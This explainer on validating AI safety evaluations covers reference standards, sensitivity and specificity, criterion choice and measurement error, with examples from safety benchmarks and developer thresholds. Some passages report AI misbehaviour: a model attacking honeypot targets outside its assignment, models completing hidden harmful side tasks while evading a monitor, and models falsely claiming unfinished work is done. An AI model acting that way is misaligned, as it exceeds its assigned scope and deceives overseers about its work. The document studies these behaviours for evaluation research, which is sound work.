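# Choosing the ground truth when validating AI safety evaluations

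## What it means to validate an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation estimates how likely an AI model is to cause harm or help someone else cause it. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on the results. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides evaluations into tests of a model's outputs alone, such as whether it gives correct virology protocols, and tests of what people do with the model. Evaluators can't release a pathogen to test whether a chatbot helped make it, so nearly all evaluations measure a proxy, such as the accuracy of the answers or the time a volunteer needs to draft a plan. Validating an evaluation means trying to find out how well its proxy reflects the risk of real harm.

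### From a score to a verdict

HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to draw harmful behaviour out of language models, is a typical example of how safety evaluations are scored. A public leaderboard called HELM Safety gives the prompts to each model. Two LLM judges (language models that assess other models' outputs) rate the safety of every reply on a five-point scale, and the average rating is the model's score. Classifying replies as pass or fail also requires a cut-off. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's data and counted a reply as a pass only when both judges gave it full marks. The pass rate across 81 models was 67%. A laxer rule could have raised this figure without any change in the models.

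*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a simple pass/fail proportion as their main or only measure.

Another cut-off, applied to the total score, turns it into a verdict on the model. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that developers compare results with those of earlier models or with fixed thresholds, then publish them as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Article 51 of the EU AI Act also names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that this classification means little if the benchmarks fail to capture the risk.

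Running HarmBench a second time would show whether the scores repeat, but not whether the low-scoring models are the dangerous ones. Checking that requires a second assessment of the same models by a different method. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes this procedure for psychology, where researchers give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome of interest on the same subjects, and compute the correlation.

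Independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet. In *STARD 2015*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) ask researchers to state whether the people who read one result could see the other. In AI studies, using the same grader for both results can also make them less independent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release, then measured how often they did, using the same automated grader for both. This makes the two rates comparable, but if the grader mistakes some harmless phrasing for a lie, the error affects both rates and makes them agree better than they should.

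### Target condition, criterion and reference standard

The phrase "ground truth" can mean three different things, which should be kept separate. A failure that OpenAI tracks in its chat traffic illustrates all three. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists it as "misrepresenting work completion", which means that the model tells a user it has finished a job when it hasn't. Suppose an evaluator writes 500 coding tasks in which one step cannot succeed, counts how often each model claims success anyway, and flags every model that does so on more than 5% of the tasks.

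- The target condition is the state that the evaluation exists to detect, whether or not anyone can observe it directly. Here it is the model's disposition to misreport unfinished work.
- The criterion is the outcome against which someone checks the evaluation. It might be that the released model misreports unfinished work in more than one in 10,000 real conversations.
- The reference standard is the procedure that decides, model by model, whether the criterion is met. An analyst might draw 200,000 conversations from the month after release, have an LLM judge with a fixed prompt label the last reply in each, and count the model as risky if the judge marks more than 20.

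The numbers are invented, though 200,000 conversations per model is about what Sheahan and Carroll drew on for their production rates.

A model may have the disposition but not meet the criterion, because its users seldom give it tasks long enough to trigger the failure. Another may meet the criterion but go undetected by the reference standard, because the judge sees only the final reply and not the command log, from which it could tell that the model's claim is false. Sheahan and Carroll remark that a judge can more easily tell whether a model misrepresented its uncertainty if it can read the model's reasoning. A judge with that access and a judge without it are two reference standards for the same criterion, and they will not always identify the same models as risky.

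Medical researchers used to call the procedure used to decide the correct answer a "gold standard". Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, reports that many now prefer "reference standard" because of repeated doubts about whether such procedures deserved the older name. According to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, researchers in most diagnostic studies cannot establish the target condition with certainty, so they can measure only how well the test agrees with the reference standard. The same holds for AI, and errors in the reference standard affect every accuracy figure calculated from it.

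### The two-by-two table

Each model gets one verdict from the evaluation and one from the reference standard, which together place it in one of four cells. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are risky and, for now, that the reference standard is always correct.

| | Risky on the reference standard | Not risky on the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation flags the model | 16 (a: true positives) | 8 (b: false positives) | 24 |
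| Evaluation clears the model | 4 (c: false negatives) | 72 (d: true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of models positive on the reference standard that the evaluation flags, here 16 of 20. Specificity is the share of models negative on the reference standard that it clears, 72 of 80. Prevalence is the share of all models that have the target condition. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are risky, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared models that are safe. Machine-learning papers usually write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value.

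Now keep the evaluation exactly as good and let the same 20 risky models sit among 1,000.

| Measure | Formula | 20 risky among 100 | 20 risky among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (a + c) / all | 20% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | 72/80 = 90% | 882/980 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | a / (a + b) | 16/24 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |
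| Negative predictive value | d / (c + d) | 72/76 = 95% | 882/886 = 99.5% |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / all | 88% | 90% |

Two in three flags are right in the small group, compared with about one in seven in the large one. The evaluation catches the same 16 models each time, but its 10% false-alarm rate produces eight false alarms among 80 safe models and 98 among 980. Medical tests behave the same way. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose positive predictive value falls from 82% to 19% as prevalence drops from 50% to 5%.

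The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

A flag multiplies the odds that a model is risky by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. In the group of 100, the odds start at 20 to 80 and become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. In the group of 1,000, they start at 20 to 980 and become 8 to 49, a probability of 14%.

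The multiplier depends on both error rates, so a high catch rate alone does not show that a test is informative. Trevethan cites a test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%, whose positive results were right 15% of the time. Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teaming, where testers try to break a model's safeguards. If an attack campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 against both unsafe and safe models, its outcome gives no information about whether a model is safe. If the probability against safe models is 0.1 instead, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Red-teamers commonly publish an attack success rate, which is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

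Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a related reason. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most cases are safe, a predictor can miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy because it labels the safe cases correctly. In the group of 1,000, an evaluation that cleared every model without testing any would be 98% accurate, eight percentage points higher than the real evaluation, but would identify none of the unsafe models.

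The 80% and 90% measured on one group of models may not hold for another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, while Bossuyt and colleagues say it is well established that they are "not fixed test properties". These positions are closer than they look. Prevalence does not enter either formula, so a change in prevalence alone affects neither figure, but a new population seldom differs in prevalence alone. If the 20 risky models in the first group had no safety training, and those in the second misbehave only deep into long tasks, an evaluation built from short prompts will catch a smaller share of the second group's risky models.

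A small sample of models also makes sensitivity estimates imprecise. Catching 16 of 20 risky models is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 58% to 92% (a 95% interval), and even 20 risky models would be hard to find when the HELM Safety pool holds only 81 models. Researchers often count smaller units instead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* counts individual evaluation records in its four cells, and Williams and colleagues compare predicted and observed rates for 60 pairings of a misbehaviour with a model release. Counting smaller units makes the estimates more precise, but a high sensitivity for risky responses does not establish a high sensitivity for risky models.

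### Concurrent, predictive and construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl distinguished concurrent validity, where the investigator measures the criterion at about the same time as giving the test, from predictive validity, where the investigator measures it later.

Sheahan and Carroll provide a concurrent example. They had 15 models answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and asked an LLM judge to mark any reply it considered misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios about deception, evasion of oversight and similar high-stakes behaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't fully trust such close agreement between ordinary chat and scenarios designed to be extreme.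 The chat data may pick up a broad safety signal that extends to high-stakes behaviour. Alternatively, everyday failures, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, may largely drive Petri's overall score as well, in which case the two methods agree because both miss high-stakes behaviour.

Predictive validity matters more for a release decision, because the developer must decide before the outcome is known. Williams and colleagues tested this kind of validity. They took conversations from a model already in use, had the unreleased model write the next reply, counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and repeated the count on real traffic after release. Such studies are still so uncommon that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between evaluation results and real-world behaviour and harm as unsolved, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*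 (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how models behave in the world.

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the attribute it is named for. Cronbach and Meehl thought this had to be investigated whenever no available criterion is fully adequate, and they gave an example in which the criterion is no better than the test. A psychologist wants to know whether a quirk in copying figures indicates compulsive rigidity, and checks it against a psychiatrist's rating. But the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. There is no reason to treat that rating as the truth against which the copying test is judged.

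Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench scores reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. If they do, one number per AI model should predict which prompts it passes. The researchers fitted statistical models to part of the data and predicted the rest, scoring the predictions by log-loss, a penalty that grows with confident mistakes. The best one-number model scored 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests buried in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text did clearly better, at 0.258. The result holds for the 81 AI models tested and might not hold for others. Still, it means that two AI models could get the same HarmBench score even if one lost points for reciting a novel and the other for explaining a poison.

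An evaluation can have one kind of validity without the others. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something he does care about. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity belongs to a claim and the evidence for it, so a benchmark may support a narrow prediction but not a broad statement about "safety". A test can also become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch because it gave regular results and had a theory of heat behind it. Safety evaluations can't yet be trusted over their criteria on the same grounds because, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, AI evaluation still lacks an explicit account of how its constructs relate to one another and to anything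 observable.

### The candidate criteria

Until such a map exists, evaluators have to pick an outcome and defend the choice. Any of them can leave out part of what matters (criterion deficiency) or pick up something irrelevant, including the influence of the evaluation itself (criterion contamination). The main candidates are these:

- Another evaluation can serve, if researchers ask whether a new test ranks models as an established benchmark does.
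- Labelled cases are responses that human experts or an LLM judge have already marked as safe or unsafe.
- A developer's threshold is a level of capability or misbehaviour above which the developer has decided to treat a model as dangerous. All three of these are internal benchmarks, meaning criteria that evaluators or developers build themselves.
- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known bad behaviour, so that they can test whether a detection method finds it.
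- Misbehaviour in deployment is what a released model does wrong in real use, as counted in samples of its traffic.
- Trials with human participants measure uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it.
- Incident records document real harm: injury, loss or damage to people, property or institutions outside the test setting.

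## How the chosen outcome decides which models count as risky

In a hypothetical example, an evaluation of ten models, perhaps a test of hazardous biology knowledge, flags models 1 to 4. Three teams try to validate the evaluation. The first counts a model as risky if it exceeds a threshold on an established benchmark (criterion A), the second if it raises novices' success in a controlled trial (criterion B), and the third if investigators link it to a serious incident within two years of release (criterion C).

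| Criterion | Models that meet it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exceeds a benchmark threshold | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
| B: raises novices' success | 1, 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 6/8 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| C: linked to a serious incident | 2, 7, 8 | 1/3 = 33% | 4/7 = 57% | 1/4 = 25% |

The evaluation and its flags are the same in every row. The first team would recommend the evaluation, and the second would call it cautious. The third would find it slightly worse than chance, because one of the four flagged models met criterion C, compared with two of the six cleared ones. A flag therefore lowers the estimated odds of an incident, multiplying them by 0.33 / 0.43, or about 0.8.

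Part of this could be noise, since one success in three is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 6% to 79%. But testing more models would not resolve the teams' disagreement about which models are risky. Model 2 is risky on all three criteria, models 6, 9 and 10 are safe on all three, and the status of the other six depends on the criterion.

Perhaps none of the teams made a mistake. Models 3 and 4 might get the biology right but explain it too badly to help a novice. Model 1 might be the most dangerous of the ten but available only to vetted laboratories. Models 7 and 8 might be mediocre, cheap and used by millions of people.

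### Capability, propensity or harm

Criterion A measures capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Criterion C measures harm. Propensity, meaning what a model tends to do in a given situation, falls between the two.

Developers mostly define their thresholds by capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Neither condition depends on whether the model would do these things unasked or whether anyone has been hurt.

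The same announcement also compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on other measures, and which model is riskier depends on the measure. Astra is riskier on capability because it is much better at turning browser flaws into working attacks. But Sol is riskier on two measures of behavior. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks alongside "honeypots", decoy targets outside the assignment that a cheating model might attack. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran all the tests itself, and the honeypot figures come from a simulation without the usual cyber safeguards, so they don't establish how either model behaves in use.

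A harm criterion also depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The researchers then calculated potential harm by multiplying estimates of each platform's reach (59% for Sol's and 3% for Sonnet's), the prevalence of such attempts, their severity and the shortfall in each reply. The potential harm from Sol was about 14 times that from Sonnet. This figure depends on assumed usage and isn't a count of injured teenagers, but it shows how models 7 and 8 could fail criterion C despite ordinary test results.

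### The bare model or the model with its safeguards

In the same announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and said it was preparing to release it. The published capability results came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for cyber defenders, and OpenAI notes that they do not describe the default production configuration. At launch, only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions. Ordinary users would get the same model behind refusals, classifiers and monitoring, which OpenAI judged sufficient to minimise the risk of severe harm. Astra is therefore positive if a study's reference standard is the developer's Critical rating, but it may well be negative if the standard is whether an ordinary user can get a working exploit out of it.

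Anthropic sells one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is reserved for trusted customers in fields such as security and the life sciences. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub that it ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations on Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying capabilities. The two configurations count as one case if the criterion applies to bare models, but as two if it applies to products.

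Safeguards can also close the gap between models. In one Anthropic test, a model had to complete a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. When the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, partly because Haiku often declined to try. When the monitor could read the reasoning, as it can in Anthropic's practice, both models almost always failed. If a success rate above 10% counted as risky, Opus alone would be risky with its reasoning hidden, and neither model would be with its reasoning visible.

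Some benchmarks let users choose whether to test a model alone or a product with safety filters. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, can grade either, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A validation study that mixes the two will have products with good filters in its "safe" group alongside models that are safe without filters.

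### An absolute threshold or a comparison

AILuminate also shows what happens when the criterion is relative. MLCommons awards five grades according to the share of a system's responses that violate its standard. Four of them compare that share with a reference system:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
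| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference system does |

MLCommons describes the reference as a composite of the results of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Good" therefore means competitive with the current state of the art, which changes. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2% of responses and a chatbot does so in 1.2%. The ratio is 0.6, so the chatbot is graded "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.5%, the same chatbot has a ratio of 2.4 and is graded only "Fair". Once the reference reaches 0.2%, no model can be graded "Very Good", because the cutoff for that grade is half the reference rate, and 0.1% is already the boundary for "Excellent". A researcher who uses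 these grades as a criterion across several editions would count some models as having become less safe when only the reference had changed.

A relative grade is still useful to a buyer choosing among this year's chatbots, but less useful to someone asking whether any of them is safe enough. Developers' thresholds are meant to answer that second question, and some are numerical. For example, Anthropic has an internal test built from engineering problems its staff have solved, and thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%.

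For biological and chemical weapons the company has no such number and relies heavily on comparison with earlier models. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic put it in CB-1 because it was about as capable as earlier models already in that class. It kept the model out of CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 had few new ideas, sometimes misread the literature by relying on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise missed.

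Anthropic then cleared the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 of CB-2 largely because it was less capable than Opus 5.5, and did much the same for Haiku 5.5. This is sensible if a model that is weaker on some tasks tends to be weaker on others. But it means the four verdicts are not independent. If the experts underrated Mythos 5.1, the error is likely to carry over to the other three, so counting them as four separate negatives in a validation study would overstate the evidence.

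The positives are uncertain too. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, so it has "conservatively treated" models as if they do. That is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, but using it as a reference standard treats a precaution as a fact, so an evaluation that correctly found a model harmless would be scored as a false negative. Similarly, in August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Until the firm rating came 25 days later, Astra could not be counted as either a positive or a negative.

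The wording of thresholds also changes. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' published terms, describes one of Anthropic's revisions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier CB-2 threshold covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised one covers models that could in effect replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist seems to fit the earlier description better.

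### Severity and time

Criterion C in the ten-model example also requires choosing how serious an incident must be and how long investigators wait for one. Suppose the incident involving model 2 happened three months after release, and those involving models 7 and 8 happened after nine and fourteen months. A team that stops at six months finds one risky model, which the evaluation flagged, and reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%. Waiting two years lowers the sensitivity to 33%, because the evaluation didn't flag models 7 and 8. If the team also counts only incidents that caused a death, and only model 7's did, the sensitivity is zero.

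The length of the follow-up window matters especially when some models stay on the market longer than others. A model withdrawn after four months has had little time to be involved in an incident, so an analyst who records it as negative is treating missing follow-up as evidence of safety. Legal definitions of a "serious" incident involve further choices about what counts.

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those justify the distinction by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Even when a benchmark uses a five-point scale, it is often unclear whether the increase in harm from 1 to 2 is the same as from 4 to 5.

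### The criterion problem

Psychologists who select people for jobs call this difficulty the criterion problem. Robert L. Thorndike, who had worked on choosing aircrew for the US Army Air Forces, described it in *Personnel Selection* (1949). He distinguished immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria. For a pilot, the immediate criterion might be passing flight school, and an intermediate one might be a commander's rating after a year in a squadron. The ultimate criterion is everything the air force wanted from the pilot over a whole career. Thorndike thought it was almost never available, so researchers have to use a partial criterion and argue, by analysing the job, that it is relevant to the ultimate one.

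In the ten-model example, the benchmark threshold is an immediate criterion and the novice trial an intermediate one. The ultimate criterion would be all the harm each model contributes to. The incident record falls short of that because it omits harm that nobody reports or traces to a model. Criterion C is closer than A to what people care about, but it may be the worse measurement.

Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor's *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950) classifies the ways a partial criterion can go wrong. Deficiency and contamination matter most here.

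A criterion that leaves out part of the harm can make a useful evaluation look worthless. Suppose the harm a model does is the sum of two uncorrelated parts with equal variance, harm from single answers and harm from long tasks, and the criterion records only the first. An evaluation that perfectly measures either part will correlate 0.71 with total harm. But the one for single answers will correlate 1.0 with the criterion and the one for long tasks will correlate 0, so the designers of the second will probably abandon it. The current version of AILuminate would be deficient in this way if someone used it to represent harm in general, because it covers only single exchanges and leaves out hazards that need a longer context.

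Contamination can make a worthless evaluation look valid. Suppose an evaluation's score is the sum of some irrelevant skill and the length of a model's answers. Suppose also that the criterion is the sum of true harm and the same length, because the judge tends to mark long answers as dangerous. If skill, length and harm are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the evaluation's correlation with harm is zero, but its correlation with the criterion is 0.5, which many people would consider a good result.

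Contamination can come from the model itself. On ExploitGym, a public test of whether AI agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, Anthropic reports only the attacks that used the intended flaw, and the model being tested judges which ones did. Testing a more capable model therefore changes the judge as well as improving the attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

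The hardest kind of error to remove comes from acting on the evaluation. After testing Astra and rating it Critical, OpenAI delayed parts of its development, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access. If no serious incident follows, a study using criterion C will record the rating as a false positive, even if acting on the rating prevented an incident. Personnel psychologists had the opposite problem when supervisors saw a recruit's test score before rating the recruit's work, which made the test look better than it was.

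### Health need measured by cost and by illness

In a study of US hospital patients, researchers could change the criterion and count the patients whose classification changed. Many health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme.

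Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the algorithm worked when judged by cost. It did not work when judged by illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

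The discrepancy arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less money is spent on people who have trouble getting to a doctor or who trust doctors less. Cost was therefore a deficient measure of health need because it missed untreated illness, and a contaminated one because it also reflected access to care.

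Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. For each predictor, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Outcome used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
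| Avoidable cost (emergencies and some hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the predictor to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the high-risk group. The differences in predictive performance were much smaller, and the cost and illness predictors each did better than the other on the outcome they were trained to predict. A developer who checked the cost predictor against cost would have found that it outperformed the others and seen no sign of a problem.

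The manufacturer, working with the researchers, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Illness counts miss patients who never see a doctor, because they have no diagnoses on record, but the counts are still closer to the programme's purpose than costs are.

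### How safety benchmarks define unsafe

AI safety benchmarks rarely explain their choice of outcome as carefully. Yu and colleagues found that 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The rest roughly follow their designers' own understanding of "unsafe". Most benchmarks (170) test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and only two search for unforeseen behaviour. About two-thirds test single exchanges, and about a third say which risks they leave out. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative, but a few coding errors could not explain such a lopsided pattern.

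They describe the usual design as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". A set of prompts stands in for an abstract idea such as safety, and a score, usually assigned by an automated labeller or an LLM judge, stands in for the answers. A validation study that uses one benchmark to check another adds a further proxy.

An evaluation can correlate strongly with a benchmark, and the benchmark with harm, while the evaluation correlates only weakly with harm. If both correlations are 0.8, the correlation between the evaluation and harm could be as low as 0.28. If both are 0.7, it could be zero, because the part of the benchmark that the evaluation tracks may not be the part that tracks harm. If the evaluation and harm are related only through the benchmark, the correlations multiply, so two correlations of 0.8 give 0.64, and a chain of three gives 0.51. Researchers can't tell which case applies without measuring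 harm directly.

Yu and colleagues suggest shortening the chain by weighting a benchmark's failure rates by how often people make such requests in real conversations:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request.

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content. By refusal rate alone, the model is weaker on violence. But sexual requests made up 5.93% of real conversations and violent ones 0.79%. The formula gives about 9 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.5 for violence, which reverses the order. The paper's table lists 1.2 and 11.5 instead, which do not follow from its inputs. The formula estimates exposure to bad answers but does not measure what people did with them.

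In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a developer can call a model safe because it failed a proxy task only if success at that task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. The proxy must therefore have a sensitivity of 100% against the dangerous task, though its specificity can be low. They think this condition may be defensible for human misuse, if evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems may reach the same end by a method that no human would use and that does not require the skill being tested.

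The teenage mental-health benchmark shows how much results can depend on labelling, even when the outcome is chosen carefully. Yu and colleagues took prevalence from a national survey of young people and based severity on a clinical scale. An LLM judge labelled every reply, and on a sample of 30 items it agreed exactly with a human expert 77% of the time. Most of the disagreements occurred where the expert had inferred a meaning that nobody in the conversation had stated.

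## What errors in the reference standard do to measured accuracy

The two-by-two table in the first section is based on the assumption that the reference standard is always correct. In practice, the standard is sometimes wrong. Each mistake puts a model in the wrong column, so a correct verdict from the evaluation counts as an error and a wrong verdict counts as a success.

### Independent errors

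Suppose an evaluation has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the true state, so that among risky models, and likewise among safe ones, the evaluation is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reference standard is wrong.

In a group of 1,000 models, 100 are risky. The reference standard marks 80 of them as risky, along with 90 safe models. The evaluation flags 72 of those 80 risky models (90%) and 9 of those 90 safe ones (10%). It therefore flags 81 of the 170 models that the standard marks as risky, an apparent sensitivity of 48%.

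| | 10% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| a: both call the model risky | 81 | 365 |
| b: only the evaluation does | 99 | 135 |
| c: only the reference standard does | 89 | 85 |
| d: neither does | 731 | 415 |
| Apparent sensitivity, a / (a + c) | 48% | 81% |
| Apparent specificity, d / (b + d) | 88% | 75% |

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the general formulas. Let π be the prevalence, Se and Sp the true sensitivity and specificity of the evaluation, and Se_R and Sp_R those of the reference standard. Then

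apparent sensitivity = [π × Se_R × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)(1 − Sp)] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − π) × Sp_R × Sp + π(1 − Se_R)(1 − Se)] / [(1 − π) × Sp_R + π(1 − Se_R)].

The first formula is a weighted average of how often the evaluation flags risky models (90%) and how often it flags safe ones (10%). The weight on the 90% is the reference standard's own positive predictive value. At 10% prevalence, only 80 of the standard's 170 positives are truly risky, so the average falls about midway between the two rates. At 50% prevalence, 400 of its 450 positives are risky, so the apparent sensitivity is much higher. But 100 of the 550 models the standard labels safe are also risky, which lowers the apparent specificity.

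Errors in the reference standard that are independent of the evaluation's own errors can only lower the apparent accuracy of an evaluation that is better than chance. They can also hide an improvement. At 10% prevalence, a perfect evaluation would flag 80 of the 170 models that the reference standard labels positive, for an apparent sensitivity of 47%. The flawed evaluation would flag 81, because it misses eight of those 80 risky models but repeats nine of the reference standard's false alarms. Its apparent sensitivity would therefore be slightly higher than the perfect evaluation's. Only the apparent specificity, 98% for the perfect evaluation and 88% for the flawed one, would show which was better.

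### Shared errors

Sherwin considers independence reasonable if the two tests work by different mechanisms. Two language models reading the same transcript hardly meet that description.

If the evaluation's errors in the 10% group overlap with the reference standard's as much as possible, with all four true accuracy figures unchanged, the evaluation raises the same 90 false alarms as the reference standard and misses only risky models that the reference standard also misses. It flags all 170 reference positives and clears 820 of the 830 negatives, so its apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent specificity is 99%. If the overlap is halfway between this maximum and the level expected from independent errors, the figures are 74% and 93%. In every case, the evaluation still misses 10 risky models and wrongly flags 90 safe ones.

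Statisticians measure this overlap with a covariance. Among risky models, the probability that both instruments flag a model is Se × Se_R plus the covariance. Among safe models, the probability that both clear it is Sp × Sp_R plus a second covariance. Positive covariances move models out of cells b and c, where the instruments disagree, into a and d, where they agree. In the extreme case, the same set of results serves as both the evaluation and the reference standard. Apparent sensitivity and specificity are then both 100%, even if those results are random. OpenAI's deployment forecast is a less extreme case, but it used one grader for both the predicted and the observed rates, so its apparent accuracy could be inflated in the same way.

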